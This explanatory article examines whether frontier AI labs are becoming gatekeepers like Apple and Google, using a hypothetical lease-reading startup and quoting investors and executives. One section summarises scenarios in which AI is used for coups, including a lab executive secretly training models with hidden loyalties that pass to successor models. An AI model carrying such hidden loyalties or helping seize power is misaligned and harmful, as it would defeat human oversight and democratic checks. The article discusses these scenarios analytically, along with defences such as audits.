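# Concentration of power among frontier AI labs, and the comparison with Apple and Google

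## The claim, and how companies come to depend on AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can afford to do this, and in 2026 many investors, founders and executives in the technology business came to fear that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, would set the terms on which everyone else builds software. Maxwell Zeff, reporting on this fear in WIRED on 30 July 2026, wrote that some people in Silicon Valley worry more about power than about safety and expect the two labs to become the next Apple and Google. Zeff himself thought that young companies with little or no profit would be unusual monopolists.

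Apple's and Google's operating systems run nearly all smartphones, and a company that wants its app on one of them normally goes through that system's store. *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* (Parekh, 2026) likens the stores to toll gates because app makers rely on them to get found, deliver their products and take payment. Google holds a similar position in search, where a website that drops out of the results loses most of its visitors.

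The comparison with Apple and Google raises two fears about AI labs, one about supply and one about customers, that people often confuse. A software company that builds on a lab's model needs constant access to it, and the lab could raise the price or refuse to sell. The other fear is about who will own the customer, which is what John Battelle thinks technology executives are quarrelling over. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (Battelle Media, 2026), he asks what happens if two relative newcomers follow big tech's playbook better than big tech did. The fear about supply is harder to picture from outside the industry because the public rarely sees the companies that build on the labs' models.

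### From chip to user

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. For example, suppose a three-person startup called Halden reads commercial leases for small shopkeepers and points out the clauses that will cost them money. A thousand shopkeepers each pay it $50 a month.

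Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that run AI models, and Google designs its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft fill data centres with these chips and rent out their use, which is the cloud layer. Halden never buys the chips, but it rents a little ordinary computing in the cloud for its website and its customers' files. A frontier lab needs vastly more computing, first to train a model over weeks or months and then to run it for customers every day.

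The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the lab adjusts during training until the model can produce useful text. Halden could not afford that training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so nobody outside can hold a copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run.

Halden uses a closed model through an API, a paid interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a lab's model. When a shopkeeper uploads a lease, Halden's software sends the lab the text, written instructions on what to look for, and a key that identifies Halden's account. The model runs on machines the lab controls, and the answer comes back in seconds. The lab charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Suppose this comes to $15 a month for each shopkeeper.

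The application is everything Halden made itself: the screens, the instructions, the checks that catch the model's mistakes, and the archive of old leases. The shopkeeper at the end of the chain may not know which lab's model read the lease. Halden is a dependent company, the term used here for a business whose product runs on a model it buys from a frontier lab.

Halden takes in $50,000 a month and pays $15,000 of it to the lab, which spends much of its income on cloud computing and chips. The remaining $35,000 covers Halden's salaries and everything else. If the lab doubled its price, Halden would have $20,000 left. Whether the lab could do that profitably depends on its market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. If Halden and a few thousand companies like it could switch to an equally good model the same week,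 the increase would probably be unprofitable.

Many companies are in Halden's position. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half of the startups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, were building AI applications, most of them on models that other companies had trained. Large firms also depend on other companies' models, including Apple, which is one of the two original gatekeepers. Apple chose to get its AI models from Google, the other gatekeeper, instead of spending the hundreds of billions it might take to develop its own, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

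### What stops when access ends

If the lab closed Halden's account, shopkeepers could still log in to Halden's website, read last month's reports and pay their bills. But new leases would pile up unread, because every request to the lab would return an error. Halden would have no copy of the model to fall back on, because it had bought only the model's answers. If it had also paid to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of leases), the lab would normally keep the adjusted version.

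A lab can do a good deal of harm without refusing service outright. It can slow the service, accept fewer requests per minute, or give its own competing product the newest model first. Ramzanali and Rajan compare outright refusal to a kill switch and note that throttling is harder to detect. Throttling may be worse for Halden in one respect, because a startup whose product becomes slightly slower and less capable loses customers without knowing who is responsible.

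Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by Brookings, forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without approval. OpenAI and Google have narrower clauses, which forbid customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models. Brookings says Anthropic's wording could cover applications as well as rival models. The labs have begun to sell applications themselves, and in February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work. A customer's lease-reading tool that complied with the terms in January might therefore have counted as a competing product by March, even if the tool itself had not changed.

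Halden can switch to another lab by pointing its software at that lab's API, rewriting its instructions, and running a few hundred old leases through the new model to see where its mistakes differ from the old model's. Brookings considers switching a real option, since a developer whom Anthropic cuts off can turn to models of about equal ability from OpenAI or Google. But it worries that all three might enforce exclusionary policies at once, because they compete for the same business customers.

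Halden's other option is to switch to an open-weight model on rented chips. The model's developer could not cut Halden off by closing its account, but Halden would have to run the model itself and would still depend on a cloud company. The developer can also keep some control through the licence. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta has required heavy users of its Llama models to sign licensing agreements.

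So Halden needs some good model, but it could switch away from any particular lab with some difficulty. Much of the disagreement about the labs' power is about how difficult switching would be.

### The companies in December 2026

Three companies are usually meant when people speak of frontier labs.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models, sells mainly to businesses, and has been a listed company since November 2026.
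- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, has the largest consumer following, and is still private.
- Google makes the Gemini models and also owns a cloud business, its own line of AI chips, the leading search engine and the Android phone system.

Around them stand companies that compete with them, supply them, or both.

- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, train large models of their own. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both in August as recovering but still behind OpenAI and Anthropic.
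- Microsoft and Amazon are cloud companies that rely heavily on other companies' models.
- Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China, and Mistral in France, have released open-weight models.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion some had expected (Pejic, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for its own listing, but it had not gone public by early December. Pejic thinks OpenAI's heavy losses would now force it to accept a low price.

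Big technology companies own a sizeable part of Anthropic. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon was to hold 14.7% after the offering and Google 13.7%. Amazon also has convertible notes, loans that it can exchange for shares, which could raise its stake to 23.8%. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock alongside the public sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had already booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

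Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, shows that these business partners have almost no votes, however, because they mostly hold a class of shares without voting rights. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board. A large investor that wanted Anthropic to treat Halden differently would therefore have to use its influence as a supplier rather than its shares. The arrangement also gives a small number of founders and trustees the formal power over a company on which thousands of others depend.

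Google competes with Anthropic for Halden's business through Gemini, but it also supplies Anthropic with computing and owns about a seventh of it. When Halden picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but gets part of the money back as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Ramzanali and Rajan describe an industry-wide web in which the same firms are one another's competitors, suppliers, customers and investors. Counting rival labs therefore somewhat overstates their independence.

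Observers also disagree about which two companies to fear. WIRED's sources named OpenAI and Anthropic in July. By December, Pejic was arguing that the race had narrowed to Anthropic and Google, because Google can pay for its models out of its other businesses and OpenAI cannot. This is one commentator's forecast, based mostly on finances, and ChatGPT still leads among consumers. But the disagreement is some evidence that no duopoly has formed yet.

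### Large, a monopoly, or a gatekeeper

A company can be very large and still have little market power. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, and investors can be wrong. Brookings cites the analyst Mary Meeker, who argued in 2025 that the leading models were becoming so alike that the business resembled selling a commodity. If she is right, even a very large lab has to accept roughly the market price.

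A monopoly, in the plain sense, is a market with one seller, and no frontier AI lab is the only seller. Brookings calls the market an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, and names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach customers or get an essential input, and that can set the terms. It doesn't have to be a monopolist. Apple makes a minority of the world's smartphones, but app makers must deal with Apple to reach iPhone owners. A monopolist also isn't necessarily a gatekeeper, because it may be the only maker of a product that nobody needs much.

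Zeff's reservation looks different once monopoly is separated from gatekeeping. Unusually high profit is the familiar sign of a monopoly, but on Pejic's figures both OpenAI and Anthropic made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's loss was about 24 times Anthropic's. This is good evidence against calling either a monopolist today, but weaker evidence about gatekeeping, because a lab that spends more than its income on the next model can still close Halden's account. The losses also suggest that the labs cannot yet charge whatever they like.

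Another difficulty with the comparison is that Halden needs only one model, so the labs compete for its business. By contrast, most people carry one phone, so iPhone owners and Android owners are largely separate groups, and an app maker who wants to reach both has to accept both Apple's and Google's terms. For the labs to hold Apple's kind of power over Halden, switching between them would have to be very expensive or difficult, or they would all have to turn Halden away.

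The comparison with phones better fits the fear that labs will control access to customers. OpenAI was approaching a billion monthly users in July, Battelle wrote, and the labs now offer those users agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant or comparing health insurance plans. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few corporations could gain extraordinary power by controlling such agents. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to get a lease checked, and the agent picks the service. Halden would then have to go through the agent's owner to reach the shopkeeper. If a second lab had different users, Halden would have to go through that lab too to reach them. The labs, however, would still have to go through Apple and Google to reach people on their phones. Parekh observes that OpenAI has built most of an app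 store of its own, while Apple and Google still control the phones' operating systems and the payments that pass through them.

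## Why concentrated power is a different problem from unsafe models

Halden's position doesn't depend on whether the model it buys is safe. The model could read every lease correctly and refuse every dangerous request, and the lab could still double its price or close Halden's account. Safety concerns what a model does or helps someone do, while power concerns who decides on access, price and use. People confuse the two partly because the same few companies are central to both. Colville distinguishes them, treating a monopoly in AI agents as a threat in addition to the agents' cybersecurity and privacy risks.

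### The two worries side by side

| | Unsafe models | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A model gives harmful answers, acts against its users' wishes, or helps someone commit a crime or build a weapon | A few companies set prices, terms and permitted uses, and the people affected have nowhere else to go |
| Who suffers | Users, and often people who never touched the model | Dependent companies and their customers, and in extreme cases all citizens |
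| What evidence would show it | Tests of the model, attempts to break its safeguards, records of incidents | Prices, contracts, refusals of access, and how many customers leave when terms get worse |
| What would fix it | Better training, stronger safeguards, limits on release | More suppliers, easier switching, rules on fair access |

Safety failures often hurt people who have no dealings with the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a person without their consent. The harm falls on the victim, so the lab has too little commercial reason to prevent it. A rival lab with better terms would protect Halden, which is a paying customer, but it would do nothing for the person in the images and might even supply another tool for making them.

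The two problems also require almost entirely different evidence. Safety researchers test whether a model would, for example, help someone make a pathogen, while a competition authority reads the lab's contracts to judge whether Halden could afford to stop using the model. Both problems are hard to investigate because the lab holds most of the records. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they trained on and what safety problems came up, but disclose little of it. A lab also knows better than anyone how many customers left after its last price rise.

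Some remedies help with one problem and make the other worse, and publishing a model's weights is the best example. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says outsiders have no control over a closed model and a medium degree of control over an open-weight one. It rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed model and almost none for an open-weight one. Someone who cared only about Halden would therefore want the lab to publish its weights, while someone who cared only about weapons probably would not.

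### Four imaginary markets

Suppose one lab sells the only model good enough to read leases, and the model is perfectly safe. The lab raises what it charges Halden from $15 to $45 per shopkeeper. Halden still takes in $50 from each, so it has $5,000 a month left for three salaries and everything else, and it must raise its own price or close. The lab could also forbid customers from using its model for legal work. No safety test would find anything wrong, because the model works as its owner intends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could lead to disaster, includes harms like these, where the technology does what its operators want.

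Now suppose that twenty labs sell equally good models at close to cost, and that every model will help a determined amateur make a pathogen. Halden can change supplier within a week and no lab has market power, but everybody is in danger. Competition makes the danger harder to remove. A lab that spent three extra months on testing could lose customers to the other nineteen, and a lab that refused to help the amateur would only lose the sale to a competitor. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of this trade-off in the real market, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

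Both problems occur together if a single lab sells the only good model and that model has a flaw. If the model misreads a common kind of clause, for example, Halden and every company like it give their customers the same wrong advice in the same month, and none of them can switch. The previous edition of the safety review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), uses the term "single point of failure" for a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few model and infrastructure suppliers as a way AI could endanger the financial system. Each bank's choice of supplier may be sensible, but no bank can see how many others have made the same choice.

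The remaining possibility is a market with many labs, safe models and low prices. The markets for lifts and kitchen appliances come fairly close to this, with several makers and strict standards. The AI market may have more trouble developing this way, because a model costs a lot to build and very little to run for each additional customer. The 2025 safety report points out that this gives the largest companies a cost advantage.

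Concentrated power and unsafe models can occur together, separately or not at all, so neither problem implies the other. Proving that every model was safe would not address concerns about the labs' power, nor would a perfectly competitive market address concerns about model safety.

Concentrated power and unsafe models could still be connected in practice, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though each can occur without the other. If competition pushes labs to cut corners, a more concentrated market might be safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes an opposing mechanism, in which a few firms earning monopoly profits could pay for more computing and staff, and so reach powerful and possibly dangerous models sooner. Both mechanisms are plausible, so it isn't clear whether more competition would make models safer or less safe.

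Experts worry about both too much competition and too little. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their ratings after seeing others' reasons. The five risks with the highest expected severity included "power centralization" and "competitive dynamics", which means racing to release systems before they are safe. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 16.6% over five years if nobody took further precautions. When they assumed practical precautions, their estimate for racing fell to 10% or below, while their estimate for power centralization stayed above 10%.

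These figures are averages of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, the collapse of democracy worldwide, or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is about a fifteenth of Anthropic's value at its listing. Two experts who gave the same number may therefore have been thinking of very different events. Still, the survey is some evidence that specialists see the two risks as separate and expect ordinary precautions to do less about concentrated power.

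### Three things people mean by power

Angelo's Fortune report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026), described Amodei as uncomfortable with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the AI industry. "Concentration of power" can cover at least three things: power over dependent companies, influence over public policy, and the ability to seize or override political authority.

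Power over dependent companies is the kind that Halden faces. The damage is mostly economic, and competition law exists to deal with it.

A company has influence over public policy when it gets governments to write rules that suit it. The extreme form is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warns of this in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He thinks the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly and give a few firms control over policy.

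A company doesn't need market power to have political influence. Thousands of small farms with no control over prices can have a strong lobby, for example. Frontier labs' knowledge gives them an unusual source of influence. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. A government may therefore have to rely on the lab selling a new model to find out how dangerous it is.

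A lab that could seize or override political authority would not need to persuade ministers, because it could ignore them or help someone else take over.

Critics often move between these meanings without saying so. The full title of the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, the study on which Colville's article draws, pairs "monopoly power" with "democratic risk". The first may well lead to the second, because monopoly profits can pay for lobbying, but each step needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly requires anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentration to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail.

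The comparison with Apple and Google is mainly about power over dependent companies. It only partly covers influence over policy. Apple and Google lobby, as the labs do, but governments have not had to rely on them to find out whether a phone could help someone make a weapon. The comparison has no bearing on the seizure of political authority, because the ability to remove an app from its store does not give Apple the means to replace an army.

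### How a small group could use AI to take over a country

The most detailed argument about such a seizure of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its starting point is that even dictators need other people. A coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a government needs officials who will carry out its policies. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

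Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist that military and government systems obey one person, perhaps during a crisis when nobody has time to argue. A lab's chief executive could secretly train a model to serve the executive's interests, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty to its successors until one of them controlled military robots. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while everyone else had much weaker ones.

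The argument is based on scenarios and assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. An AI's loyalty, open or secret, also matters only if governments and armies rely heavily on AI. When Forethought published the work in April 2025, it considered the secret loyalties that researchers could then produce basic and easy to discover. The argument does meet the standard of explaining why correction would fail, because the correction is people refusing to take part, and AI would replace those people. It is harder to explain why the rest of the army, the courts and rival labs would stand by. Forethought replies that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. That seems a fair answer for the first days of a coup but a weaker one for the years after it.

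The risk depends on the number of labs, but less than Halden's problem does. A second lab with an equally good model and separate owners would solve most of Halden's problem. Forethought thinks a coup is considerably more likely if only one project leads the field, and notes that AI has many features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. But it still sees a serious risk with several equal companies, because a single executive or official could misuse any one of them.

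The leading project might not be a business. In one of Forethought's stories, the US government merges all frontier development into a single project. The project's director replaces the human staff with loyal AI systems and eventually sends robots to surround the White House. The danger comes from control over the AI systems, not from market power.

Anthropic has tried to train its models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a substitute for human refusal. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and refuse as a soldier might refuse to shoot at protesters, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. Claude must never assist the most flagrant attempts, whatever the argument for them. In less clear cases, it should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly,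 whether elections, courts or the press can check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

The fair means include building better products, so a lab that won every customer because it had the best model would have gained its position legitimately, though Halden would still depend on it. Askell and Carlsmith mention an employee who refuses to break antitrust law, so Claude should presumably decline to help fix prices. It could probably help with a lawful price rise, even one that ruined Halden.

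The safeguard has an obvious weakness, because Anthropic both writes the document and trains the model. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match their intentions, and that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document. The executive in Forethought's account of secret loyalty would train the next model differently, so Forethought also recommends audits for hidden loyalties, testing by several independent groups, and security that can withstand a lab's own senior executives.

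### The case against separating the two worries

Some of this work counts against separating the two problems cleanly. If safety includes what a model helps someone do, then helping someone overthrow a government is a safety failure. Askell and Carlsmith treat it as one, and they count an illegitimate takeover by a group of humans, including Anthropic's staff, among the worst catastrophes they can imagine. Forethought adds that the danger exists even if developers succeed in making AI follow human intentions, because a perfectly obedient system could obey the wrong person. The two problems are therefore the same when someone uses AI to seize political power, but most of the founders and investors who compare the labs with Apple and Google are worried about their supplier's power over them.

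Safety reviews have also treated market concentration as a risk in its own right. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gave it a full section, which covered both the dominance of a few companies over decisions about AI and the chance that a flaw in one popular model would cause failures in finance, healthcare and other sectors at once. The report also acknowledged that there was no established method for predicting how such failures would spread. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the section on market concentration but kept a shorter passage on single points of failure. Because they meant the new edition to complement broader assessments such as the United Nations panel's, which does discuss monopoly profits and political power, we can infer little from the change about how serious they think the problem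 is.

Single points of failure connect concentrated power to unsafe models less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues warn that models from different developers may share the same weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, having five competing suppliers would protect Halden from market power and high prices, but all five models could still misread the same clause.

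A better argument for merging the two problems is that the people who hold power over AI also decide how safe it will be. The United Nations panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and concludes that these companies now make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and the threshold for release. Outsiders can't easily check those decisions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the most advanced systems. When few people can examine a model, a dangerous flaw is more likely to go unnoticed. This gives safety researchers a good reason to care about concentration, but it is a weaker reason to merge the two problems, because a lab could open its models to every qualified researcher and still charge Halden $45.

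Safety measures can concentrate power. Forethought expects labs to keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons, which would leave those capabilities with a few insiders. It therefore recommends that labs share them with several independent parties, and that governments avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Companies that depend on a lab's models could face a smaller version of this problem. A lab that restricts its best model on safety grounds also decides which companies may build on it, and those it excludes may not be able to tell whether the lab was worried about danger or competition.

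## What investors, founders and executives say, and what they stand to gain

Some investors expect the labs to keep their best models to themselves even if those models are harmless. Martin Casado, who leads AI investing at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), predicted in a post on X that eventually only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them. Doshi quotes the post in *The Shelf Life of Intelligence*. Everyone else would get smaller models trained on the outputs of the powerful ones, a method called distillation, or would use the powerful ones only inside the labs' own applications. Halden would then have to build on the weaker model while the lab sold shopkeepers a lease reader that used the better one.

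Raghu Raghuram, Casado's colleague, replied with an economic reason: if a model costs too much to train and run for the lab to offer it widely, the lab has to earn the money back by selling finished work instead of access. Doshi roughly estimates that OpenAI took in 3.6 times GPT-3's cost while that model led the field, but only about 1.1 times GPT-5's.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that hoarding makes most sense for a lab with a narrow lead, which can build products that nobody else can match yet. A lab far ahead of its rivals does best by selling access at a high markup. If several labs are level, access becomes cheap and the profit is in products. Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic in the narrow-lead group, but it also counts five to seven labs near the frontier and says hoarding would probably wreck the two labs' API revenue. If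 this analysis is right, Casado's prediction doesn't require a monopoly, and close competition could even bring it about.

The prediction has partly come true, but because of fear of misuse rather than the cost of training. The venture investor Tunguz wrote in *The great segmentation* in August 2026 that Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, only to approved partners. In November, Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* relayed an Axios report that many employees of both labs thought their most capable internal models too unsafe to release. Halden would lose access either way, but a lab worried about misuse might let it in after checking it, which a lab that wanted Halden's customers would not do.

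Casado has sat on the board of Cursor, a coding tool that bought models from the labs and competed with their own coding products. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, but a16z still backs many startups that hoarding would hurt. Casado also distrusts regulation, and in a statement to the US Senate listed policies that let a few large corporations dictate AI's future "among the most dangerous risks for the American people".

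### How an investor in a startup could lose

A venture capital firm buys part of a young company and usually gets its money back only when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. An investor in Halden therefore needs the company to do more than survive.

The simplest danger is that the startup's income goes straight to its supplier. Halden keeps $35 of every $50 it takes in. But by Doshi's account, Cursor reached $1 billion in annual revenue by November 2025 and spent roughly all of it on API costs. Cursor may have chosen this, since a startup with plenty of investors' money can sell at cost to win customers.

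Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of the technology company Strike48, told Techstrong.ai that Anthropic had sharply raised its prices on the older models his company had settled on, and had also discontinued them (*Silicon Valley turns on Anthropic as safety rhetoric clashes with commercial ambition*). For a time this cost Strike48 $30,000 a day. Leehealey concluded that Strike48 should not have tied itself to particular models.

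A supplier can also copy the startup's product. Sarah Wang, who invests in AI companies with Casado, described the labs' method in Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*. A lab raises money, spends it on computing, gets a better model, puts the model into its own application, wins users, and raises more money while everyone is excited. Casado added that rich companies once had to wait for their engineers, but a lab can now turn money into a better model within a year with a team of ten or twenty. He said that if Anthropic could keep raising three times more in every round, it could outspend all the companies built on its models combined and expand into their markets, though he called this an open question.

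An a16z article quoted in New Savanna's *Whoops singularity has been put on hold* (2026) tells founders that the most exposed product is a strong model connected to common office software such as Slack and Google Drive, with some code to coordinate AI agents. The labs already sell this themselves. Halden is a little safer because it has its own checks and an archive of old leases, but a lab's general legal tool might still be good enough for most shopkeepers.

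Investors also worry about who would buy the startup. The natural buyer for Halden is a larger legal software company. If shareholders expect a lab to take that company's customers too, the company's shares fall and it has less to spend on acquisitions. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, recall that the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, cut the valuations of leading software companies within hours. But the labs buy startups too. According to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*, the investment firm Madrona came to own shares in both labs by accident, because OpenAI bought one of its startups and Anthropic bought another. A lab may be a worse buyer for Halden, since it can threaten to build the product itself if Halden asks for too much.

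Madrona's Matt McIlwain told a conference that AI applications were growing faster than any other businesses his firm had seen in two decades, The Information reported. He was optimistic about them but asked, "Can they remain durable?"

### Where the venture money went

OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture money committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Fritjofsson and Sellers report that venture investors spent $300 billion in the first quarter, $188 billion of it on four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. Waymo makes driverless taxis, so its share is unrelated to power over software startups.

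The labs didn't necessarily take this money from companies like Halden, because other companies still raised $112 billion, in line with recent quarterly highs. But fewer startups raised money. The number of US deals fell by 26% from a year earlier, while the total invested rose by 190%. Fritjofsson and Sellers also say that the revenue a startup needs before it can raise money has roughly doubled in five years.

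Casado thinks the most important question is whether a lab can raise more than all the companies that depend on it. He told Hammond, in *a16z's Martin Casado*, that if Anthropic raised $30 billion, the companies downstream of it could not match that sum together. The $81.3 billion from Anthropic's November listing is nearly three-quarters of the total that venture-backed companies outside the big four raised in the first quarter, and most of those companies don't build on Anthropic's models, so Casado's arithmetic seems sound. But a lab has to spend most of its money on computing, and it may never find small markets, such as leases for small shopkeepers, worth its attention.

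Fritjofsson and Sellers complain that "what if model companies do this?" has become investors' catch-all objection to new startups. If enough investors turn Halden down for that reason, it may fail even if no lab competes with it.

### Founders who buy from the labs, and founders who offer an alternative

Quinn Slack runs Amp, a coding startup that has long been a customer of Anthropic and now competes with its coding tool, Claude Code. He said that if the model race has just one winner, that company "can push around and stomp their customers". The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which quotes him, adds that Claude Code overtook Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue. Slack gains if customers distrust Anthropic. But he was talking about a single winner, and someone who agreed with him might well be glad that OpenAI and Anthropic are both strong.

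Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, another customer, told Techstrong.ai that companies were realizing that model providers are "competitors, not utilities", and that every company should be able to replace the models it uses. Tom Siebel of the software company C3.ai, also a customer, said Anthropic had unlimited pricing power that "borders on abusive", but thought customers might move to Chinese or open-weight models. Siebel's two claims don't fit together well, because a supplier has to limit its prices if its customers can leave.

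Some companies that depend on the labs also worry that the labs will develop AI too slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI unnerved some of their startup customers when they pledged to slow AI development, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup may have promised its own customers something that only next year's model can do, a kind of dependence that the comparison with a toll gate leaves out.

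Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. He expects the labs to matter less. According to 1752vc, an investor newsletter, he predicts that companies will use frontier models for experiments and move their regular work to open and private ones. He also expects companies to route each task to whichever specialised model suits it, which he discusses in his interview in a16z's *Hugging Face's CEO on open source AI*. For example, Halden could send ordinary leases to a cheap open model and only the strange ones to Claude. Hugging Face has more than $100 million in recurring annual revenue and would benefit directly from such a shift. Nvidia would benefit too, and Tunguz lists $13 billion for Hugging Face among its investments in open AI.

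Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, calls the industry's direction "feudalism with better branding", because two or three companies would own the essential resource and everyone else would rent it on their terms. He is spending $100 million of his own money to prevent this, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). He is also behind an investment fund, Laude Ventures, which could profit if more good companies come out of open research. Still, most of the people quoted here spend money to make money, and a large donation is better evidence that he believes what he says than an investment would be.

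Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which telephone and computing companies could have kept closed. Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee made the web open for anyone to build on without permission. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while Konwinski says a new frontier model costs billions to train, more than his $100 million could cover. He therefore wants public money, philanthropy and companies to support a shared research centre, though he admits it could not match the largest labs' budgets. The centre might keep independent researchers near the frontier, but it would not necessarily give Halden another supplier.

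### Executives of companies that compete with the labs

On 14 June Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay on X warning of a world in which every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". It drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. In July he explained how this could happen. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his argument that businesses give AI labs knowledge as well as fees. Each time an employee corrects a lab's model, the lab can learn something about how that business works.

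In Halden's case, the lab would see which clauses Halden looks for and which mistakes it fixes. The contract determines whether the lab can train on this data. Even if the contract forbids it, the lab knows roughly how much Halden buys, and could conclude that reading leases is a good business.

Nadella advises companies to keep their own data in the cloud and to use software that lets them switch between models. Nolan points out that Microsoft sells both. ProMarket says Microsoft has a deeper interest, because computing and models are complements, products that people use together, like printers and ink. If models become cheap and interchangeable, customers have more left to spend on the computing that Microsoft sells, and its capital spending had reached $37.5 billion in a single quarter by early 2026. But Microsoft has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nadella was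 criticising companies that Microsoft partly owns.

Alex Karp of Palantir went further on television, saying that business customers were privately "livid" with the labs for taking their most valuable data and charging high prices for tools that often don't deliver. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. Palantir sells a product that it says lets companies use any model without exposing their data. Karp's complaint about weak tools is hard to reconcile with the fear that the labs will dominate, because rivals could normally win over disappointed customers easily.

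Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Mark Zuckerberg dated 10 August, argues that safety comes from a balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He had made the same case much more briefly in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. He told Axios, for *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than the specific risks other people talk about.

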